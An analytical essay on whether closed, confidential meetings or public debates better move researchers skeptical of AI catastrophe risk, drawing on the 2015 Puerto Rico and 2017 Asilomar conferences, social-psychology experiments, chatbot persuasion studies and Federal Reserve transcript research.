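# Closed meetings and public debate as ways of engaging researchers skeptical of AI risk

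## The 2015 and 2017 conferences and the public arguments around them

AI researchers disagree about whether their field could one day cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. An AI risk skeptic is a researcher who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely, too remote to work on now, or a distraction from the harms AI already causes. Since the mid-2010s, people who take the danger seriously have tried to persuade skeptics in two kinds of setting. One is the closed meeting, which is invitation-only, excludes the press, and requires participants to agree not to report who said what. The other is the public debate, in which named people argue opposing positions before an audience or on a lasting record, for example on stage or on social media. Skeptics have also used both settings to try to persuade people worried about the danger that they shouldn't be.

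The usual examples of closed meetings are two conferences organized by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), one in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and the other at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started FLI in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. Most of the record of the two meetings also comes from FLI. It is good enough for dates and programs, but its claims of success call for some caution.

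### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics attended, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The organizers admitted no journalists and did not make the meeting public until it was over. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research center, provided the money and organizational support, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

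A skeptical researcher would have known most of the eleven-member scientific committee by reputation. It included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. So even a researcher who doubted FLI was being invited largely by senior people in the field.

The program opened with a morning of overview talks and then had four three-hour sessions:

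- the economic effects of AI, on Saturday afternoon
- "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", on Sunday morning
- "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on Sunday afternoon
- the law and ethics of autonomous systems, on Monday morning

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved version makes further improvements faster, and the result soon far exceeds human ability. The speakers on it were Tallinn, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had argued that there was reason to worry. The organizers asked the Sunday morning speakers to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon, so a researcher could talk about how far off human-level AI was without taking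 a side on whether it would be dangerous. Both full days also had more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and breakout groups on the beach.

Only one of this conference's four themed sessions covered the extinction scenario, though Russell also gave an overview talk on the long-term future. That is relevant to any claim that the conference changed minds about extinction.

### Asilomar, January 2017

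The second conference took place at Asilomar, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their own work. According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), a workshop for researchers with FLI grants ran on 4 and 5 January, and the main conference from 6 to 8 January. Well over 100 people attended, and IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, put the number at 150. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project (a grantmaker) and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Tallinn thus funded and spoke at both conferences, and CSER (2017) names him among its three co-founders, all of whom spoke or sat on panels at Asilomar.

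The organizers of the 2017 Asilomar conference kept the structure of the 2015 program, with sessions on economics, human-level AI, superintelligence (AI that far outstrips people), and law, policy and ethics, but the guest list changed. Asilomar drew three researchers who doubted that superintelligence was a present concern: Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Andrew Ng of Baidu; and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The caption to the 2015 group photograph names none of them. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who study the harms AI does now, also came to Asilomar. Of the two meetings, Asilomar is therefore the better test of what happens when well-known skeptics attend.

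Even there, the program did not have the skeptics debate the main subject, superintelligence, with the people worried about it. LeCun and Etzioni sat on the panel about human-level AI and Ng on one about automation and work, but none of them was on the nine-person superintelligence panel. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes those panelists passing a microphone down the line and agreeing one by one that superintelligence was possible, until Musk said "No" and the room laughed because everyone knew his views.

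The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended the Asilomar conference, saw a purpose in the mixture of topics. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, he joked that guests could tell their friends they had come to hear about jobs and weapons and had merely been in the area when Musk talked about superintelligence. FLI did not describe its program that way, but Alexander's reading fits both schedules and would explain why researchers known as skeptics could accept the invitation without much risk to their reputations.

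### The Chatham House Rule and FLI's version of it

FLI said that it held the Puerto Rico meeting under "Chatham House Rules". The London think tank Chatham House adopted the Chatham House Rule in 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*. As Chatham House words it, participants may use the information they receive, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. If that is not strict enough, Chatham House may hold an event "off the record".

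FLI explained its own rule differently, saying that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". This is stricter about content than the standard rule. If a roboticist remarked over coffee that she had begun to take the danger seriously, the standard rule would let a colleague write that one participant had said so, without naming her. Under FLI's rule, he would need her permission to write even that.

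The Future of Life Institute was looser about attendance than the standard rule, which protects the identity of everyone present. Its *The Future of AI* (2015) publicly lists participants with biographies, and the group photograph is labeled with the names of nearly everyone in it. The roboticist's remark would not have been attributed to her, but anyone could have learned that she had been in San Juan.

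The promise at Asilomar was called "frieNDA", a pun on NDA, or non-disclosure agreement. The term is older than the conference. ORD Camp, an informal gathering that took its wording from the technology retreat Foo Camp, asks guests, as a courtesy, to treat anything they hear in confidence as if they had signed an NDA, and to write about the event as participants and not as reporters. According to Slate Star Codex, the Asilomar policy discouraged blow-by-blow accounts of who said what, so that people would not worry about how others might report their words.

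Neither meeting stayed wholly closed. Most of the Puerto Rico speakers later posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). After Asilomar, FLI published slides and videos with each speaker's approval, and by 2 February 2017 its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had directed subscribers to a recording of the superintelligence panel. The conversations in breakout groups, at meals and in corridors were the main part that remained confidential. Any effect that depends on secrecy has to come from those conversations, which left the least evidence.

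### The kinds of skeptic

The skeptics in these disputes held different views. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected many of the skeptics' arguments and sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". They clearly disagree with the skeptics, and their survey is more useful for its range than for its judgments. They also separate "denialists", who dismiss the danger altogether, from "skeptics", who grant some risk but doubt its extent. Calling people denialists presumes that they are wrong, and the definition at the start of this section covers both groups.

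Some skeptics think the catastrophe is implausible. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, said the worry came from confusing real advances in one part of AI with the enormously harder task of building a machine with a will of its own. Others think the danger may be real but is too far away to worry about now, and they often compare such worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng held that the future was too uncertain for such concerns to compete with immediate and better-defined problems.

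A different objection is that nobody can study the problem yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposals for controlling a future general AI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He objected to designing specific mechanisms for a technology that no one understood, but not to raising awareness.

Other researchers object that worry about AI risk draws attention away from other problems. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that talk of imminent superintelligence was "a distraction" from nearer and possibly devastating problems, including job loss and terrorists with AI tools (*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017).

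These positions have different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's mind. Someone who thinks the danger is a century away should respond to shorter forecasts, and events can shorten forecasts without a conference. Metz notes that in January 2016 DeepMind unveiled a machine able to beat professional players at the board game Go, two weeks after LeCun had called such a machine unlikely. Answering Littman's objection would take evidence that safety work on present systems will carry over to later ones. Weld could accept short forecasts and useful safety research and still think other problems deserved the attention.

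In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Tegmark wrote that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference put the odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50%. If he was right, many of those who still doubted the risk must have done so for reasons other than their forecasts.

### The public arguments

The dispute also continued in public. In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* argued that the spread of such anxiety was as much about media relations as about technology. Tegmark complained that within a day of FLI's open letter of January 2015 the press was describing it as "apocalyptic". In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a live video, and Musk replied on Twitter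 that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". In March 2018 Brooks debated the writer Sam Harris at a conference that Amazon hosted in Palm Springs. Brooks told Harris that he had made the problem up, and Etzioni then came on stage from the audience and criticized Harris for three minutes. This debate had an audience, but the conference was closed to the public, and Metz relied on a recording that *The New York Times* obtained. The best-known formal debate, the Munk Debate, took place in Toronto in June 2023.

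### Four things that "moving a skeptic" can mean

When people say that a conference or debate moved a skeptic, they may mean any of four changes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A private update is an unannounced change in what a person believes. To detect one, somebody has to ask the person in confidence, preferably before and after the event. FLI surveyed the people at Asilomar, but the survey it describes measured support for different versions of its 23 principles, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

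A public update is a change of position that someone states under their own name, where colleagues and followers can see it and there is a dated record. Signing a joint statement is not necessarily a public update. Weld signed the Asilomar principles, but in one interview he both agreed with the principle on avoiding strong assumptions about the limits of future AI and called the worry behind it a distraction.

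A change in research shows up in papers, grants and hiring. Musk announced a $10 million donation at the end of the Puerto Rico meeting, and Conn reports that nearly 300 applications followed and that FLI chose 37 teams to share the first $7 million. The applications show that people were willing to do the work once it was funded. We can't infer from them how many applicants had been skeptics, or whether any had changed their minds about extinction, because someone who thinks the danger is remote can still find the technical problems interesting.

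The last is a new willingness to let students and colleagues work on the subject. A professor can still think the worry is misguided but stop discouraging a postdoc who shares it. Slate Star Codex retells a story from one of the Asilomar talks about a postdoc who hid his AI safety work from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly doing the same. The story is at least third-hand. If it is true, neither man needed to be persuaded about AI, only to know that the other would not hold the work against him. A survey of their beliefs would have missed this problem.

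All four changes can also happen in reverse, with a worried person becoming less worried, and skeptics have tried to bring that about in private. On 19 November 2014, six weeks before the Puerto Rico meeting, Zuckerberg had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, along with two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives. According to Metz, the Facebook group spent the meal trying to persuade Musk that he was wrong. Despite the private setting, they failed. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to LeCun, one of the two researchers. Within three years, Musk and Zuckerberg were trading insults in public. Neither would discuss the dinner in detail.

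## Why it is hard to give up a position taken in public

The usual argument for meeting skeptics in private is that people lose face, or expect to, when others see they were wrong. A researcher who has told reporters for years that worry about superintelligence is silly can't easily say otherwise on a stage, the argument goes, but might over dinner, where nobody will report it.

The argument is that privacy makes it easier both to change one's mind and to tell people about the change. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on both claims, but with students, adults recruited online and scientists from other fields. None of the experiments focused on AI researchers, so applying the results to AI risk skeptics is an inference.

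### What a stated position does to later thinking

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) describes a classic experiment on sticking to a stated answer. In it, 101 New York University students matched the length of a line with one of three others. The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials each student first learned that three other participants had all picked the same wrong line. Some students sat face to face with these participants, who were working for the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and saw the supposed answers as lights on a panel, which an accomplice controlled.

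The experimenters varied whether the students recorded their own answer before learning the others' answers. The table shows the average number of times a student then gave the same wrong answer as the majority.

| What the student did first | Face to face | Behind a partition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | – | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect | 1.67 | 1.37 |
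| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote down an answer were much harder to sway, whether or not they signed it. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students who didn't sign still felt that someone could see what they had written. Writing on an erasable pad, which left no trace, had a weaker effect. So the resistance seems to come partly from wanting to be consistent with oneself and partly from having a record. A closed meeting removes the audience, but a skeptic's old interviews remain on record.

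The students in this experiment had written down correct answers, so commitment protected them from being talked out of the truth. Someone worried about AI could use the result to explain why skeptics don't change their minds, and a skeptic could use it to explain why researchers who have stated a view are better able to resist eminent colleagues who are mistaken. The experiment is about how firmly people hold a position, and it gives no reason to think that people who hold one more firmly are wrong.

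A stated position can also affect how people think about the question afterwards. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group answered confidentially, while everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenters told some of them that this person was liberal, others that the person was conservative, and the rest nothing about the person. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half did so afterwards.

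Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which is higher when a person sees more than one side of a question and connects them. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

Among people who had not yet taken a stand, those who expected to face a stranger whose views they didn't know averaged 2.05, while those whose answers were confidential averaged 1.56. Among people who had already taken a stand, the order reversed, with averages of 1.39 for those expecting to face the stranger and 1.64 for those whose answers were confidential. The difference between the two confidential groups was not significant. Taking a stand narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it.

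I would expect advocates of closed meetings to like this result, and it does support them, but only modestly.

 

The two committed groups differed by only a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and participants had taken their positions just a few minutes earlier. Tetlock and colleagues also measured how people thought, not whether they changed their minds. The effect may be larger for someone who has been giving interviews for ten years, but the experiment can't show that. A closed meeting also differs from the confidential condition because guests still have to answer to the colleagues in the room, whose opinion may matter more to them than the public's.

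The result was the opposite for people who had not taken a position. The most complex thinking in the experiment came from uncommitted people who expected a stranger to question them. A student who has never said anything about AI risk may think harder about it before giving a talk than in a confidential chat.

Uncommitted people also moved toward the views of an audience when they knew what those views were. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 4.80 when their answers were confidential, 5.49 with a liberal audience and 4.37 with a conservative one. People who had committed to a position did not shift significantly. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move toward the audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. Guests at the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences could easily guess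 what their hosts thought, so a guest who sounded more worried by the end may not have stayed that way.

### Conversations without a human judge

If fear of being judged keeps people from changing their minds, they should change them more readily when no human is there to judge. Studies of chatbots and conspiracy theories offer a way to test this.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then read and answered the model's counterarguments to those specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

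*Science*, which published the study, later issued a warning about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reported that the paper and the analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that the public dataset contained stray rows. The researchers told the journal that corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and size. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data. The main analyses now included 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the reduction was still about 20%.

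Participants in that study knew that they were talking to a machine, which may have helped them change their minds because they could admit doubt in private, without losing face in front of another person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether this mattered in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", but a language model wrote all the replies. About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest some other belief that most experts reject. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and being told "AI" or "expert" made no significant difference.

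Not everyone in the expert group believed the label. 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), which could have hidden an effect of the label if those who most disliked being corrected by a human left. But Boissin and colleagues still found no effect when they assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their mind.

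A later result is even harder to reconcile with face-saving. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) chose conspiracy theories about COVID-19 because they expected people to be more defensive about their health. Participants' confidence fell by about 7 points when their conversation partner was labeled an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better.

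Ballot and colleagues also asked participants how much the conversation had threatened their face. Participants rated the threat higher under the AI label, but the ratings did not predict how much they still believed afterwards. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which did help explain the difference in belief between the two labels. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike, though the excluded participants did not differ detectably from the others in initial belief, age or education.

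So participants in these studies changed their beliefs even when they thought they were talking to a human. But they thought that human was a stranger on a screen, no colleague was watching, and few of them probably had careers that depended on the theory in question. To test the argument for closed meetings more closely, researchers could tell half of the participants that their coworkers would read the conversation. None of these studies did that. The studies are evidence against the idea that people can't back down in front of another person, but they don't show whether people back down in front of an audience that knows them.

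The chatbot experiments also suggest that the arguments matter more than the setting. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The chatbot worked about as well when the researchers announced beforehand that it would try to change people's minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Its effect shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

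It would be a mistake to expect the same result from a good briefing on AI risk. The model could draw on a large stock of evidence against popular conspiracy theories, but AI risk skeptics and worried researchers disagree about forecasts and priorities, and nobody can look up the answers to those questions.

### Scientists who stop believing their own findings

An audience matters more directly when someone who has changed their mind decides whether to say so. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) describes experiments from the 1970s in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied people who gave way in a brief argument. Onlookers thought less of them, but the person who had persuaded them thought more of them. This favors private conversation, which has a persuader and few or no onlookers.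 However, the people who gave way had put up little resistance, and onlookers might be kinder to someone who changed their mind after a long argument.

The Loss-of-Confidence Project provides evidence on how often scientists admit a change of mind. It began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped to publish. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, invited other psychologists to make similar statements about findings they had come to doubt because of their own mistakes, and received statements about 13 studies. In an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, about 12% reported a case that would have qualified for the project.

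By a looser standard, 44% of the scientists in the survey had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record. Respondents were recruited through social media and mailing lists, and many were psychologists, whose field was then preoccupied with unreliable results. The percentages may therefore not hold for scientists in general, but the gap between private doubt and public admission is still large.

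Fear for one's reputation was not the main reason that people gave for keeping quiet:

- 68% did not feel sure enough
- 46% thought that the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction
- 33% worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings
- 25% lacked a suitable place to publish a correction, and as many did not know how best to communicate it
- 24% worried about how others would see the loss of confidence

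People may understate their concern for their own reputation, even when they answer anonymously. But if these answers are roughly right, a meeting that removed all fear of embarrassment would leave the most common obstacle in place. That obstacle might well be bigger for an AI risk skeptic, who has no old dataset to reanalyze and would be revising a judgment about the future. A prominent skeptic couldn't give the second reason on the list, because their statements have attracted plenty of attention.

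Scientists may also overestimate how much their reputations would suffer. Fetterman and Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding, which was their own for some participants and a colleague's for others. In half of the scenarios the original scientist then wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and in the other half that "I still think the effect is real". Participants rated the harm to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5.

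The scientists expected a failed replication to harm their own reputation more (2.87) than they said it would harm a colleague's in their eyes (2.24). They also judged colleagues who admitted being wrong less harshly than those who did not (2.09 against 2.38). The scientists overestimated the harm from a failed replication, but the evidence that they misjudged the effect of admitting error is much weaker, as it reached significance on only one of five measures. On most measures, they expected an admission to make little difference to their own reputation.

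The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 could also arise because scientists rating a colleague were predicting their own reaction, and people may imagine themselves to be more forgiving than they are. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites studies suggesting that the fear of reputational harm may be well founded. A skeptic's situation also differs from the one in the scenarios. Scientists in general might respect a skeptic for changing their mind, but the colleagues and followers who shared the old view might not, and the skeptic may be most afraid of losing their respect.

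### A simple model of when people announce a change

A small model helps to show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a person has already changed their mind and is deciding whether to say so. Let *V* be what they would gain from being known to hold the new view if it is right, and *q* how confident they are that it is. Let *L* be the standing they would lose if people held the change against them, and *p* the chance that people would. The person announces the change when

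*q* × *V* > *p* × *L*

| Case | Expected gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent skeptic, 80% sure | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | Stays silent |
| Same skeptic, after learning that colleagues are more forgiving | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Announces |
| Same skeptic with forgiving colleagues, but only 50% sure | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Stays silent |
| Student with no public position | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | Announces |
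| Same student, with a disapproving professor | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | Stays silent |
| Prominent skeptic, speaking only to a closed meeting | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | Tells the room |

The skeptic's first three cases show why correcting an exaggerated fear might be enough for someone who is fairly sure, but not for someone still in doubt. The student has no earlier statement to take back, so she has little face to lose. If she keeps quiet, it is because of what her professor might think, as with the postdoc in the Asilomar story. Privacy could help her too, by keeping her views from her professor.

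The model treats *V* and *L* as separate, but in practice fame raises both. People listen to a well-known skeptic who changes sides partly because they used to argue the opposite. So we can't conclude from the model that prominent people will stay silent. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in AI, both announced in 2023 that they had become more worried. The model also leaves out people who would speak up no matter what they might lose, because they think honesty requires it.

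In the last case, the closed meeting makes it worthwhile for the skeptic to tell the others there that her view has changed, but the first case still describes what she would face outside it. Privacy can make it easier for her to revise her position in the meeting without leading her to revise it in public. When a reporter next asks her about superintelligence, her old answer is on record, and she has the same reasons as before not to contradict it. If she repeats that answer, she will be defending it to an audience again, and people in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues thought least flexibly in that situation.

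## How confidentiality changes what people say in a discussion

The experiments on stated positions studied people one at a time. At a meeting, people also react to each other, and an invited skeptic has to decide how much to say in front of the other guests. The best evidence on how confidentiality affects that decision comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. For years its members thought their discussions were private, and then they learned that the public would be able to read what they said.

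### The transcripts that survived

The committee has 19 members: seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Only 12 vote at a time, but all join the discussion. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had typed up the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

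Greenspan had argued against publication, telling Congress that the committee could not function if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public.

The news surprised nearly everyone on the committee, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used it to test whether people disagree less when outsiders will read their words. In the period they studied, 1989 to 1997, Greenspan would propose an interest rate and the other members would then give their views. Meade and Stasavage used the transcripts to record whether each member disagreed with him aloud.

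After 1993, members disagreed aloud less often, even when Meade and Stasavage allowed for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. Dissent in the formal votes did not change, as one would expect if publishing the discussions caused the drop, because the Federal Reserve had always published the votes. Members also became less likely to object in the discussion and then vote for the proposal anyway.

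The votes are a weaker check than they look because members rarely dissented in them to begin with. Meade's earlier paper *The FOMC* (2005) found an official dissent rate of 7.5% under Greenspan, although members disagreed with him about 30% of the time when discussing the short-term interest rate. The drop in spoken disagreement also appears in a much longer record, the 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 coded in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026). Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Afterwards the rate fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, and by less than half as much among the regional presidents.

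Publishing a discussion can discourage dissent because outsiders may take disagreement as a sign of incompetence. In an invented example, good forecasters judge the economy correctly 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, and two committee members judge it independently. Two good forecasters will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two poor ones only 52%. An observer who starts out thinking that the members are equally likely to be both good or both poor should put the chance that they are good at 61% if they agree and 27% if they disagree. A member who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason to go along with a colleague she thinks is wrong, though less of one if the observer sees only the committee's decision.

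### Better preparation and more conformity

Publication might also improve a discussion. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for two effects of publication in the same transcripts: a discipline effect, where members prepare more because outsiders will see how well informed they were, and a conformity effect, where they stay closer to the group.

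The meetings had two main parts. Members first gave assessments of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing, and Greenspan said little. Later he set out the policy he wanted, and members had to respond more or less on the spot. Hansen and colleagues expected to find discipline mostly in the economic discussion and conformity mostly in the policy discussion.

The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and used software that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. They also compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so a newcomer has more to gain or lose from what outsiders read. The comparison also removes the effects of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a recession. The table shows each change in the policy discussion as a percentage of the average before publication.

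| Policy discussion | Average change after 1993 | Change for a newcomer relative to a member with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | no significant difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | no significant change | +3.5% |

Members spoke at greater length but asked each other fewer questions, and newcomers withdrew most from the back-and-forth. In the economic discussion, however, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. This fits the idea that they prepared more.

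The evidence that members talked differently is stronger than the evidence that they suppressed dissent. For most of their data, Hansen and colleagues predicted dissent from the topics members discussed rather than observing it directly. On average, predicted dissent did not change, whereas Meade and Stasavage found a drop in dissent. The difference between newcomers and veterans was small, and it was not significant when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent or sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40. Editing may also explain part of the average fall in the number of statements, since the Federal Reserve began lightly editing speakers' words after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

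Hansen and colleagues also tried to work out whether discipline or conformity mattered more. They measured a member's influence by whether others later talked about the topics she had raised. After 1993 newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting, and the researchers concluded that discipline was at least as important as conformity. They did not claim that monetary policy had improved. The measure is also imperfect, because a newcomer who had only become better at guessing what Greenspan would want to discuss would score higher too.

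Iaryczower and colleagues also estimated how often members recommended the right policy. In their statistical model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. They found that publication made correct recommendations less likely in booms but more likely overall, mainly because members hid their leanings toward high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. These results are estimates from the model, not a count of decisions that turned out well. They still show that less disagreement is not necessarily a loss, because what people say only in private includes both honest doubts and biases they would be embarrassed to defend in public.

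### Arguments for secrecy and for publicity

James Madison said that full publicity would have made delegates to the 1787 US Constitutional Convention more reluctant to give their true opinions, and he thought secrecy had been critical to the convention's success. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the convention with the French assembly that began writing a constitution in 1789, which debated in front of spectators. In his view, closed doors made it easier for delegates to change their minds, but also easier to bargain over their own interests. In public, even selfish speakers had to argue as if they cared about the common good, which he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", and speakers who have to give such reasons may end up bound by them.

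Simone Chambers, another political theorist, thought that people meeting behind closed doors may rely on arguments that appeal only to those present, because nobody in the room will challenge them. She thought that people speaking in front of a crowd may give up on careful reasoning and say whatever pleases the audience. If she is right, guests at a closed meeting about AI risk could come to agree on an argument that an outsider would quickly refute.

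David Stasavage, who co-wrote the Federal Reserve study, also argued that public debate can leave two sides as polarized as they were before. Representatives who want their own side to think they are loyal have a reason to repeat its position, whatever they have learned. Listeners know this, so they learn little from the debate. Representatives who deliberate in private don't have to keep proving their loyalty, so they are freer to share what they know.

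Iaryczower and colleagues found that once the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts were public, the regional presidents' recommendations responded more to unemployment in their own regions. The presidents favored lower interest rates when regional unemployment was high compared with the national rate. They may have wanted people at home to see them standing up for the region, though they might also have been passing on useful local information. A researcher speaking in public also has a home audience, made up of colleagues, students and followers who expect to hear a familiar position.

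In the theoretical work that Hansen and colleagues review, people who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform when they speak publicly, but people who know their ability may exaggerate their disagreement to look more confident. If that is right, a public debate could make a graduate student more cautious and a famous skeptic more extreme. The Federal Reserve studies provide some evidence that newcomers conform, but they don't show how a celebrity behaves in a debate.

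### Parliaments with the doors open and closed

Parliamentary committees often meet in private, while floor debates are public, so researchers can compare the two. In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues developed a "Discourse Quality Index" to score what politicians say, and applied it to debates in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Coders look at, among other things, how well speakers justify their demands, whether they appeal to the common good, and whether they treat counterarguments with respect. A member of the German parliament who interrupted a colleague in an abortion debate with "You deserve a slap in the face for that!" is at the bottom of the scale.

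Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues (2005), in *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures*, reported that debate was better when it was not public, mainly because participants were more respectful. It was also better when the parties were less polarized on the issue and when the political system rewarded consensus.

Comparisons between committees and floor debates are weaker evidence than the Federal Reserve's transcripts. Nobody suddenly switched a committee from private to public, and committees differ from floor debates in ways other than privacy, such as being smaller and having members who are more likely to know each other. Some of the best examples also had advantages besides privacy. Bächtiger and Lindell use a closed Swiss committee debate about languages in the constitution as a model of good practice, but its members also worked in a consensus system, disagreed only mildly, and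 wanted a solution that every language group could accept. A closed meeting between AI risk skeptics and worried researchers might have none of these advantages.

Respect may also be the wrong thing to aim for. Bächtiger and Beste argue that the qualities of a good discussion don't always go together. Respect matters a great deal for mutual understanding, but good reasons may matter more for finding out what is true. Bächtiger has also objected to treating politeness as respect. According to *Deliberation and respect*, he thinks questioning, disputing and insisting are central to a good discussion and that researchers undervalue them. By his standard, a pleasant weekend of discussion would be a failure if nobody pressed a skeptic on how they could know that superintelligence was a century away, or a worried researcher on how they could know that it wasn't.

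### Conformity in a closed room

Confidentiality keeps outsiders from learning what people say in a meeting, but the other participants still hear it. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee were under pressure to conform even when they thought nobody else would know what they had said. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, who said that a young, career-oriented president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". His remark appeared in a 1987 book, six years before the committee learned about the transcripts.

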